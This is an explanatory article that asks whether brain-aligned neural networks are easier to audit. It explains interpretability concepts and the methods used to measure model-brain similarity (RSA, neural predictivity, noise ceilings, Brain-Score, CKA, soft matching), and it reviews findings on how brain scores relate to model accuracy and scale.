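# Does similarity to human brain representations make a model easier to audit?

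## What is the claim, and why might it be true?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rules it follows by adjusting millions or billions of connection strengths until the outputs are good enough, so even the people who built a network often cannot say what it responds to. Brain alignment is the degree of similarity between the activity inside a network and activity recorded from brains. Neuroscientists have compared the two for more than a decade, and they often turn out to be similar.

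Some researchers hope that more brain-like networks will also be easier for people to examine, because a human should be able to make sense of a system that organises the world roughly as a human brain does. If so, developers could make systems more transparent by raising a measurable score. But this reasoning conflates three properties: matching recorded brain activity, agreeing with people's judgments of which things are alike, and being readable to a person who looks inside. A model can have one of these without the others. Agreement with people's judgments, called human-similarity alignment, is measured from behaviour, without a brain scanner.

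### Representations, units and features

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. Each position in a list is a unit, or artificial neuron, and the whole list is that layer's representation of the photograph. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a wheel. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced how these features combine from layer to layer. The model builds a circle detector from curves, a dog head detector from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector from wheels and windows.

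A language model works on text, usually by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Each word has a representation in every layer that depends on context, so "bank" after "river" gets a different list of numbers from "bank" after "savings". A feature is often spread across many units. The famous example comes from older, simpler systems that learn one fixed list of numbers for each word, based on which words occur together. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near "queen". *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) credits this finding with reviving interest in what such spaces contain. The step from male to female is roughly the same whichever word one starts from, which makes it a direction in the space. If a representation has the entries x₁ to xₙ, a feature with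 direction w has the strength w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A feature that sits in a single unit is the special case where one of the w's is 1 and the rest are 0.

An inspector would like every feature to be that special case. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal classifier in which each unit fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red, but adds that real networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one unit. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the well-known example of a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though not because they share some subtle visual property. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two units if their directions lie 120 degrees apart,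 say at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first is present, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which later layers can treat as "absent", so no information is lost. But if all three are present, the activity sums to zero and the layer can't represent any of them. Superposition therefore works only for features that seldom occur together, as is true of most features in photographs and text. In this example, the inspector is left with a first unit whose value changes with all three features and a second that rises for one and falls for another.

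The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activity of one layer of the first. It converts each representation into a much longer list of candidate features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Because only a few entries can be active at a time, each tends to represent a pattern that recurs in the data. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with 7,680 entries for image models whose layers have 768 units, and allowed 38 active entries for each small patch of an image. These entries are better to inspect than raw units. But SAEs aren't trained to find features that people would recognise, so somebody still has to check whether a given entry corresponds to one.

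### What the brain side of the comparison consists of

Most of the brain data come from two kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. It covers the whole brain without surgery, but each voxel, the smallest unit it measures, is typically two or three millimetres across and combines signals from hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes record the electrical spikes of single neurons or small groups with millisecond precision, but they reach only a small patch of tissue. Because they require surgery, most such recordings come from animals. The two methods can still produce similar results. In an early study that Muttenthaler and colleagues describe, researchers showed the same pictures of common objects to monkeys with electrodes and to people in a scanner, and found that pictures that evoked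 similar activity in one species tended to do so in the other.

That study looked at inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral visual stream. This stream is a series of areas that supports object recognition and runs from the back of the head along the underside of the brain. Neurons further along it respond to more complex things. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* reports that neurons in area V2 respond to natural textures, those in V4 to surface shape, and those in inferotemporal cortex to particular combinations of features, such as faces. Image classifiers show a similar progression from edges to objects, so researchers commonly pair early layers with early areas and late layers with late ones. Craver, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, qualifies this pairing with the word "putatively".

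For language models, the counterpart in the brain is the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond when a person hears or reads sentences. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that language models predict these responses even when trained on no more language than a child could realistically be exposed to.

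Most researchers model a subset of neural responses, such as one visual area, and leave out the rest of the brain, as Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. A "brain-like" score therefore describes a model's resemblance to only that part of the brain, and only for the pictures or sentences presented.

### Audits and inspectability

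An audit examines a model to find out what it responds to, aims at or conceals. Auditors can learn a good deal by trying inputs and recording outputs, but different internal processes can produce identical outputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that return the same sorted list by different procedures. This is why auditors also want to look inside the model. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how earlier interpretability research related inputs to outputs, for instance by asking why a system denied one person a loan and not another, while newer "mechanistic" research studies relations between the computing elements within the system.

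Looking inside a model helps only if the person looking understands what is there. Inspectability is how well a person can say or predict what a feature responds to after seeing evidence about it, usually a set of inputs that activate it strongly. Prediction is the stricter test, because a plausible description can still be wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tied understanding to prediction and complained that most measures of explanation methods had ignored the human user. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, treat interpretability as "intrinsically a human property", which only tests on people can establish. A statistic computed from the model alone, brain alignment included, can at best predict how inspectable the model is.

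### The claim as a chain

Put in full, the claim that brain alignment makes a model easier to audit has three links:

1. The model's representations resemble those of the human brain.
2. Therefore its features resemble human concepts.
3. Therefore an inspector who examines those features finds what matters.

There are decent reasons to expect some resemblance between models and the brain. Image classifiers and visual systems both have to recognise objects under changing light, angle and background, and the earliest successful image networks took their layered design from visual cortex. Feather and colleagues mention a stronger version of the idea, that highly capable networks all converge on one universal way of representing the world. They also give the counterargument that the best code for a system depends on its physical constraints, which are quite different for a brain and a computer.

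The step from brain similarity to shared concepts assumes that people's concepts are products of their brains. If a brain and a network both represent dogs as close to wolves and far from teapots, then people already have words for the network's groupings. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe much interpretability research as building a bridge from a network's representations to a simpler space that researchers can understand. Building the bridge should be easier when the representations already resemble that space.

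Another argument is that copying the brain's way of coding could give a network less tangled units. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), research on superposition and on sparse coding (the use of few active neurons at a time) suggests that artificial networks have denser, more tangled representations than the brain, which might make them harder to interpret. This argument applies only if the resemblance extends to individual units, because a network might reproduce the brain's pattern of which images are alike while its units stay as tangled as before.

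An auditor trying to find what matters can at least search for familiar concepts. For example, someone who suspects that a loan model relies on postcodes can look for a postcode feature, if the model's features are recognisable.

There is also circumstantial evidence from image classifiers. *Concept Alignment* (2024) notes that classifiers hardened against adversarial inputs, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool them, produced more interpretable saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. The paper takes this as a sign that the added robustness came with a more human-like representation. The finding involved no brain recordings, so it supports a connection between human-likeness and interpretability but doesn't show whether similarity to brain representations matters.

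### How each link can fail

A model that acts like a person may still not resemble the brain internally. Feather and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is insufficient evidence, because many internal processes can produce the same behaviour. They also say that resemblance varies between brain areas, with models coming close to the available ceiling on common tests of inferotemporal cortex but falling far below it in one frontal area of the primate brain. This is awkward for auditing, because the match is good for object recognition, and an auditor worried about what a model aims at would probably prefer a match somewhere else.

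Even if a model's representations closely match the brain's, its features may not be human concepts. *Concept Alignment* states that correspondences between representations "do not guarantee that models are actually using human-understandable concepts". One difficulty is that brain alignment describes a pattern over many units at once, whereas an inspector generally reads features one at a time. A more basic difficulty is that brains are also hard to read. Neuroscientists have recorded from visual cortex for decades and still cannot say what many of its neurons respond to. A perfect electronic copy of a person's visual cortex would be as brain-aligned as possible, but an inspector would still face all the open questions of visual neuroscience.

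Features that match human concepts may still not help an audit. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays relies on a label that one hospital stamps in the corner of its films. Anyone shown the images that activate the feature most strongly would name it within seconds. But the auditor benefits only after finding that feature among several thousand and learning that diagnoses depend on it, and similarity to the brain doesn't direct the auditor to it.

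Features that look familiar can also mislead. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested six image models, and people were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose model from Meta. Yet DINOv2 came last on two of the three measures of how well people had understood those features. An inspector who is confident in a wrong description has little reason to check it further.

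### Who has made the connection

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022) tried a very literal version of this idea in *Coupling Visual Semantics of Artificial Neural Networks and Human Brain Function*, using the brain to label a network's parts. They reduced fMRI recordings of 184 people watching film clips to 64 "functional brain networks", each a weighted combination of voxels with its own course of activity over time. They then fed the same film frames to a range of image classifiers and matched filters, which are units repeated across the image, with the brain networks whose activity correlated most strongly with theirs. The average correlation between matched pairs was above 0.2 for nearly all the classifiers. The paper presents the method as a new paradigm for interpretability.

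A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation, and choosing the best match from many candidates inflates the correlation. Labelling a filter with a brain network also helps only readers who already know what that network does. The study did not test whether the labels helped people understand the filters.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) instead recommends changing how models are designed, using more accurate human data, more human-like tasks and more biologically realistic architectures. Such an architecture might include the recurrent connections found in visual cortex, where signals loop back as well as travel forward. The aim is models that are "not only more interpretable but also more deeply aligned with human thinking". The work links these two benefits on the basis of findings it calls preliminary.

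Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence vs. neuroscience*, distinguished two meanings of interpretability. For AI researchers, they wrote, interpreting a model means understanding how its components contribute to its output. For neuroscientists, it means matching those components to something in the brain, such as a particular area or the presence of feedback from higher areas to lower ones. A component with no such match is uninterpretable to a neuroscientist, even if an engineer understands it well. They plotted brain alignment and human readability on separate axes. A model high on readability but low on alignment serves AI researchers but not neuroscientists, while a model high on both serves both groups. They concluded that the two goals can be pursued in parallel and independently.

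A diagram with two axes also allows for a model that matches the brain well but that nobody can interpret. Kar and colleagues were not writing about audits and do not dwell on this case. It would refute the claim, though, and their argument does not rule it out.

Different explanation methods give different accounts of the same feature, and there is no agreed ground truth for choosing between them. Kar and colleagues therefore proposed checking explanations against primate behaviour and neural recordings. They expected the methods whose accounts fit these data better to be more promising, all else being equal. Their proposal is about choosing an explanation method for an existing model, not about whether making the model more brain-like would make it easier to explain.

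By 2026 the stronger idea was widespread anyway. Colin, Oliver and Serre call it "a common assumption" of alignment research that fitting models to human perception makes their features more human-like, which makes their representations more interpretable. They add that direct evidence "remains scarce". Their own experiment supplies some, but it starts from people's similarity judgments. The works they cite for the assumption start from such judgments or from where people look in an image, not from brain recordings.

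## How is similarity between a model and a brain measured?

A layer of an image model may have 768 units, while a scan of one person's visual cortex yields thousands of voxels, and nobody knows which unit should be matched with which voxel. Researchers therefore can't subtract one list of numbers from the other. Instead, they compare the distances between pictures in the model with those in the brain, fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activity, or search for the best pairing of units with neurons. The choice matters because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

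### Representational similarity analysis

The simplest way around the problem is to avoid matching units with voxels. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, set out RSA as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. RSA uses only the distances between a system's own responses, so one can check whether a person and a model both represent a dog as closer to a cat than to a truck, even if they have nothing in common unit by unit.

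Suppose a model layer has two units, and a researcher feeds it four pictures. The units respond to the dog with (4, 0), to the cat with (3, 0), to the car with (0, 3) and to the truck with (0, 5). The researcher treats each response as a point on a graph and measures the straight-line distance between every two points. Dog and cat are 1 apart, while cat and car are √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 apart. The researcher then shows the same pictures to a person in a scanner, calculates how much the voxel activity patterns differ for each pair, and ranks the model distances and the brain differences separately from smallest to largest.

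| Pair | Model distance | Model rank | Brain dissimilarity | Brain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1.00 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| car–truck | 2.00 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| cat–car | 4.24 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| dog–car | 5.00 | 4 | 0.7 | 3 |
| cat–truck | 5.83 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| dog–truck | 6.40 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |

The two orderings are the same except that cat–car and dog–car are swapped. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here the squared differences add up to 2 and n is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The correlation would be 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

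One reason to compare the ranks of distances instead of the distances themselves is that fMRI may reflect neural activity in a nonlinear way, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. If the true distance between two patterns doubles, the measured distance might rise by only 50%. This distortion is less likely to change the order of the distances than their sizes.

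The researcher also has to choose how to measure distance. A common alternative to straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns, which ignores the overall strength of a response. In the example, dog (4, 0) and cat (3, 0) are the same pattern at different strengths, so their correlation distance is 0. The distance between car and truck is also 0, and all four animal–vehicle distances are 2. Measured this way, the model distinguishes only animals from vehicles, yet its Spearman correlation with the brain is still 0.83.

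That score is rather high for such a crude model. Nili and colleagues recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, when some models predict many equal distances. Tau-a compares every pair of entries in the table, adding a point if both systems order the pair the same way, subtracting one if they disagree and giving nothing for a tie. It then divides the total by the number of pairs. The detailed version of the model gets 13/15 = 0.87 and the animals-versus-vehicles version gets 8/15 = 0.53. In a simulation where Nili and colleagues knew the true model, Spearman's correlation ranked two crude category models above it, but tau-a did not.

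Real studies use more pictures. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* used 50 natural photographs in one of its comparisons, which gives 1,225 pairs, and compared every layer of each model with every brain region. Four pictures are far too few to rule out luck, even when the correlation is 0.94. To test for luck, researchers shuffle the picture labels on one table and see how often the shuffled version matches as well. Four labels have only 24 arrangements, and two of them reach 0.94 (the correct one and the one with dog and cat swapped), so the result would come up by chance one time in twelve. The toolbox requires at least 20 pictures for this test. Nili and colleagues call passing it "a very low bar", because many quite different models capture some part of how a brain area arranges pictures.

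Neither table in RSA has to come from a brain. A researcher can fill one with people's judgments of how different the pictures look, and the same calculation then measures human-similarity alignment. A model's high "RSA score" is therefore evidence of similarity to a brain only if the second table came from brain data.

### Neural predictivity

RSA summarises a whole brain area in one set of distances. Neural predictivity instead tests whether a model's activity contains the information needed to predict each neuron or voxel separately. For one neuron, the prediction is a weighted sum of the model's units:

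ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the model's units for a picture, and ŷ is the predicted response. The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit the recordings. Suppose a neuron fires 8 times for the dog, 6 for the cat, 3 for the car and 5 for the truck. Weights of 2 and 1, with b = 0, reproduce all four responses exactly. If the two units' activities for a new picture of a bus are (0, 4), the formula predicts 4 spikes, and the researcher can check this against the neuron's actual response.

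Fitting the weights is harder with a real model. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compressed each layer's activity to 30,000 numbers for their main comparisons and had at most 22,248 training pictures for any one person or animal. With more weights than pictures, endless combinations of weights can fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would predict new pictures badly. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a cost for large weights. It picks the weights that minimise

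Σ(y − ŷ)² + α(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

where y is the recorded response and the sum runs over the training pictures. If α is 0, this is ordinary linear regression. As α grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the formula relies less on accidents in the training data. Gokce and colleagues chose α by cross-validation, which means fitting the weights on part of the training data and keeping the α that best predicts the rest.

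The researcher computes the score only from pictures that were not used in the fitting. For each neuron or voxel, the researcher correlates the predicted responses with the recorded ones across these pictures, then combines the correlations within a brain area. Gokce and colleagues take the average, while Feather and colleagues recommend the median because a few odd neurons can distort an average.

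A model has many layers, so the researcher also has to choose which layer to compare with each brain area. Trying them all on the test pictures and reporting the best result would inflate the score. Gokce and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer using only the training pictures and keeping the same layer for every person or animal in a dataset.

The size of the dataset also affects the score. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the weights with more pictures, predictions improved by a roughly constant amount for each doubling of the data, although the models had not changed. A difference between two published scores may therefore reflect how much brain data each laboratory had.

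Neural predictivity also measures only how well the model predicts the brain, not the reverse. If a model has a thousand units that correspond to nothing in the recordings, the fitting procedure can give them weights near zero, with little effect on the score. A high score therefore means that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neurons' responses, but not that most of the layer is brain-like.

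### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. The best score any model could get on a particular set of recordings is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers show each picture several times, split the repeats into two halves, average the responses in each half and correlate the averages.

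Suppose the two halves of the data correlate at 0.6. The full set is more reliable than that because it contains twice as much data as each half. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives it a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. That is the expected correlation between two noisy sets of recordings, but a perfect model's predictions would have no noise. Feather and colleagues explain that the correlation between two noisy measurements of the same thing is roughly the square of the correlation between one of them and the truth. A perfect model would therefore correlate with the recordings at about √0.75 ≈ 0.87. If a model's predictions correlate with them at 0.52, its corrected score is 0.52/0.87 ≈ 0.60.

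Feather and colleagues also correct for noise in the weights. They fit the weights separately to each half of the recordings and correlate the two sets of predictions. If that correlation is 0.9, the divisor falls from √0.75 ≈ 0.87 to √(0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 0.82, and the corrected score rises to 0.63.

Ceilings differ widely between recording methods. In the datasets that Gokce and colleagues used, the average ceiling was 0.98 for a large set of electrode recordings from monkeys, 0.51 and 0.55 for two fMRI sets, and 0.30 for a set of scalp recordings from people. The scalp figure was that low even though they had kept only the ten people with the cleanest signals. A raw score of 0.29 would be corrected to 0.30 on the monkey data and 0.97 on the scalp data. The correction is necessary for a fair comparison, but when the ceiling is that low, a small error in estimating it can change the final score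 substantially.

RSA needs a ceiling too, because people's distance tables are noisy. Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate. For the upper one, they average everybody's tables and correlate each person's table with the average. This estimate is too high because the average includes each person's own noise. For the lower one, they leave that person's table out of the average, which makes the estimate a little too low. A model that scores between the two does as well as any model could on those data. If the ceiling is far below 1, the researcher needs better recordings before looking for a better model.

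Monkeys' brains differ, so one monkey's neurons predict another's imperfectly, even after correcting for noise. Feather and colleagues want researchers to report this brain-to-brain similarity beside every model's score. They would count a model as passing on a given measure if its distance from the brains is statistically indistinguishable from the brains' distance from one another. Brain-to-brain similarity is typically lower than the noise ceiling, so a model at 70 per cent of the ceiling might already predict a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do.

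### Brain-Score

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare when each laboratory uses its own pictures, recordings and formulas. Brain-Score is a public platform that runs many models through the same tests and ranks them. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*, and its developers now work at MIT and EPFL in Switzerland.

Each Brain-Score test, or benchmark, combines a set of recordings with a way of comparing them to a model. Brain-Score shows the model the same pictures that the animals or people saw, compares its responses with the recordings and corrects for the noise ceiling. Researchers can run some benchmarks on their own computers, but they must submit a model through the Brain-Score website to get a score on all of them. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test data.

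The Brain-Score leaderboard ranks models by their average score across all benchmarks. *Integrative Benchmarks* justifies this on the grounds that the best model of a domain should explain all the neural and behavioural data. The overall score therefore reflects more than similarity to brain activity. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes the vision results as a table with a row for each model and columns grouped into neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks. If one model scores 0.6 on the neural tests and 0.2 on the behavioural ones, and another scores 0.4 and 0.5, the second ranks higher when both kinds count equally (0.45 to 0.40), although it matches the brain less well. The neural columns are therefore a better guide to similarity to brain activity than the overall rank.

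A score is also hard to interpret without the formula used to correct it for noise. Brain-Score's *Benchmarks*, a page of the platform's documentation, explains that a model with a raw score of 0.8 gets a final score of 1 if the ceiling is also 0.8. Below the ceiling, the result depends on the formula. An older set of instructions, preserved by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, gives an example with a raw score of 0.428, a ceiling of 0.749 and a final score of 0.326. Dividing the raw score by the ceiling gives 0.57, and squaring that gives the final score, which turns a correlation into a share of variance. In a benchmark proposal from June 2026, a Brain-Score developer describes squaring the correlation before dividing by the ceiling, which would give 0.24 for the same example. Which rule is right depends on whether the "ceiling" is the reliability of the data or the highest correlation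 a model could reach.

The set of benchmarks has grown since the original 2018 paper. *Brain-Score* covered only object recognition, with neural and behavioural tests, and called its own scoring system "far from complete". Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) argued for combining experiments from many laboratories into one suite, so that a model could not succeed by fitting a single dataset. Version 2.0 of Brain-Score added language models and made it easier for outside researchers to contribute data, benchmarks and metrics. By June 2026, Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories*, a listing of open-source projects, described the collection as having more than 100 benchmarks.

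The methods have changed too. Many of the older vision benchmarks use partial least squares (PLS), a relative of ridge regression that first condenses the model's activity into a few combinations of units that vary with the neural responses. Language benchmarks used ordinary linear regression until BKHMSI (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed switching all of them to ridge. Schrimpf agreed in February 2026 that the platform should use ridge from then on and keep the old versions in the code for reference. Around the same time, KartikP (2026), the developer who made the June proposal, was preparing a set of 20 tests, of which 16 use ridge regression and 4 compare distance tables, as in RSA.

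The June proposal, *Add Li2026 (Triple-N) macaque NSD neural benchmark*, also shows that scores can depend heavily on details that never appear on a leaderboard. It would add recordings from five monkeys that viewed 1,000 natural photographs, which people had also viewed in a large fMRI study. The first version measured each neuron's response in whichever time window suited that neuron best. KartikP replaced this with a fixed window, from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, because Brain-Score's other tests of this kind use it. But the noise ceiling still came from the best windows, so it was about 0.08 too high and every model's score was too low until KartikP recalculated it. The proposal was still under discussion in June.

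A Brain-Score is a composite, so its value depends on which benchmarks it includes, and rankings from 2018 and 2026 use different sets. *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026) presents a separate framework that covers more than 60 model architectures for images, video and language.

### Centered kernel alignment and soft matching

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019 to compare neural networks with each other. It first subtracts each unit's average response, so that the dog in the four-picture example moves from (4, 0) to (2.25, −2) and the cat from (3, 0) to (1.25, −2). It then takes the dot product of each pair of pictures, rather than the distance between them. The dot product is large when the same units respond in the same direction to both pictures. For dog and cat it is 2.25 × 1.25 + (−2) × (−2) =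 6.8, and for dog and truck it is −9.9. If K and L are the two systems' tables of dot products, the score is ΣKL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²), summing over all entries. It lies between 0 and 1. Unlike rank-based RSA, CKA uses the sizes of the entries, so a few very strong responses can dominate the score. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that CKA was among the best measures at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones and at agreeing with comparisons of the models' behaviour. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one system's points to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, was also among the best at both. Linear predictivity agreed only moderately with the behavioural comparisons.

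Soft matching compares two systems by pairing their individual units. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) describe each unit by its list of responses to all the pictures, called its tuning curve, and pair units so that partners' tuning curves are as similar as possible. If both systems have the same number of units, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing, and the score is the average correlation between partners. For systems of different sizes, Khosla and Williams compare the task to shipping goods between warehouses. Each of the N units in one system sends 1/N of the goods, each of the M units in the other receives 1/M, and shipping costs more between units with less similar tuning curves. The cheapest plan may split one unit's goods among several partners, which is why the matching is "soft". The fixed shares keep a large network from looking similar to everything,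 as it would if each unit were simply matched to the most similar unit in the other system. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains copies of both. Without fixed shares, each small network matches the large one perfectly. Soft matching gives a score of 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

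### What each measure ignores

Each of these measures is insensitive to some differences between two systems. For example, rotating the four pictures 45 degrees clockwise about the origin, with the axes fixed, moves the dog to (2.83, −2.83), the cat to (2.12, −2.12), the car to (2.12, 2.12) and the truck to (3.54, 3.54). All six distances stay the same, so the RSA score is still 0.94. Neural predictivity doesn't change either, because the regression can undo the rotation with new weights. But the first unit, which used to respond only to animals, now responds to all four pictures, which would matter to anyone reading the units one at a time. The soft-matching score does change with rotation, and is only 0.39 between the model and its rotated copy. It doesn't depend on the order of the units, so a copy with its two units swapped would score 1.

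Rotation is a special case of linear remixing, in which each new unit can be any weighted sum of the old ones, as long as no information is lost. Another case is multiplying the first unit's activity by ten. Ordinary regression can keep its predictions the same by dividing that unit's weight by ten. (Ridge regression does so only approximately, because it penalizes large weights more than small ones.) In RSA, however, dog and cat are now farther apart than car and truck, and the correlation with the brain drops from 0.94 to 0.77.

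| Measure | What it compares | Changes to the model that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | The order of the distances between pictures | Rotation, and anything else that preserves this order (exact for Euclidean distances, approximate for correlation distances) |
| CKA | Dot products between pictures | Rotation, and scaling all units by the same factor |
| Neural predictivity | Predicted and recorded responses to new pictures | Any linear remixing of units (exact for ordinary regression, approximate for ridge) |
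| Soft matching | Tuning curves of individual units | Only the order of the units, plus each unit's baseline and scale if the score uses correlations |

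## How brain-like are current models, and what does a high score show?

On common tests of object vision, the best image models predict activity in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex almost as well as another monkey's brain does. Feather and colleagues estimate that the models reach about 90 per cent of that animal-to-animal level, and give a similar figure for people viewing natural photographs in a scanner. But very different models get similar scores, and some of the activity they predict may have little to do with recognising objects.

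### From rising scores to a reversal

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons in inferotemporal cortex do. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained to predict their responses. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped the visual system, and that engineers building better classifiers would also give neuroscientists better models of the brain. From 2018, researchers could use the Brain-Score benchmark to check whether better classifiers were still better models of the brain in each new generation.

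For several years, image classifiers became more brain-like as they became more accurate. Their accuracy is usually measured on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a model has to sort into a thousand categories. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares models' ImageNet accuracy with their Brain-Score results for inferotemporal cortex. The brain scores rose with accuracy until models classified about 70 per cent of the photographs correctly and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate models, the match with the neurons got worse. These trends follow the best brain match at each level of accuracy, not the average model.

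The group had found a similar reversal in a 2023 study with other recordings. Monkeys looked at different points in natural photographs, which let the researchers map how strongly each part of a picture activated a neuron. In the 2025 article, Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of models from a public library, of which 111 classified objects as accurately as people and four more accurately. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate models, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better brain match. Among the more accurate ones, size, number of layers, training data and type of architecture did not explain the differences in brain match.

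Linsley and colleagues think the newer models succeed by using cues that primates don't. To test this, they had people mark the parts of photographs that matter for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that most influenced each model's decision. Agreement improved with accuracy at first, then fell sharply as models came to rely on background textures and watermarks. This comparison measures human behaviour, not neural activity, so it doesn't prove that such cues caused the drop in brain scores. But training models to use the parts people had marked improved their match to inferotemporal cortex, which supports the explanation.

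### More training helps, up to a point

Gokce and colleagues found a plateau instead of a decline. They scored more than 600 image models against eight datasets: three sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, two sets of fMRI scans of people, two of EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) and one of MEG (magnetic fields just outside the head). Most of the models came from an earlier project in which Gokce and Schrimpf had varied how much training each one got. The training sets ranged from 565 to 1.4 million pictures, and the models had between about 150,000 and 304 million connection strengths.

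To describe how the score grows with training, they fitted a curve:

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

Here S is the brain score and X is the amount of training, measured in pictures, connection strengths or computation. E is the plateau the score approaches. A and α determine how far below the plateau a model starts and how quickly the gap closes, and λ flattens the curve when X is very small. If E is 0.6, A is 3, α is 0.25 and the λ term is negligible, training on 10,000 pictures gives a score of 0.30 and training on 100 million gives 0.57. Another 10,000-fold increase, to a trillion pictures, gives only 0.597.

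The real scores levelled off in the same way for every type of recording. Adding training images raised scores more than making the models larger. Gokce and colleagues also compared the curves with 12 models they had left out of the fitting, some trained on about two billion images. The scores of these 12 models followed the predicted curves.

The level that models reach differs greatly between datasets. When Gokce and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the recordings, they got these average correlations, already corrected for noise:

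| Recordings | Participants | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in visual cortex | 2 monkeys | 0.80 |
| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 people | 0.69 |
| fMRI, THINGS dataset | 3 people | 0.46 |
| MEG, THINGS dataset | 4 people | 0.45 |
| EEG, second THINGS dataset | 10 people | 0.45 |
| EEG, first THINGS dataset | 10 people | 0.25 |

A shortage of brain recordings may account for much of the gap between these scores and 1, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models are unlike the human brain. For the last four datasets, the fitted curves suggest that the scores would keep rising towards 1 if researchers had more brain data for setting the regression weights, though that is a long extrapolation.

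Architecture mattered mainly when models had little training. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on visual cortex, scored well after very little training. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to combine, scored poorly at that stage. The gap narrowed with more training, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, ended up with similar scores despite large differences in size and training data. Further training on brain recordings helped only slightly, raising one model's average score from 0.529 to 0.535.

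Unlike Linsley and colleagues, Gokce and colleagues found that brain scores still rise with accuracy among models that are at least 40 per cent accurate. The correlation was 0.67 for 142 models trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for 124 trained on Ecoset, another collection of photographs. But that threshold is well below the 70 per cent at which Linsley and colleagues saw the trend reverse. Gokce and colleagues' analysis also leaves out models trained on internet-scale data, which are among the most accurate in the other study. The two results may therefore describe different parts of the same curve. Neither gives much reason to expect that the next improvement in classifiers will make them noticeably more brain-like.

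### Many different models tie

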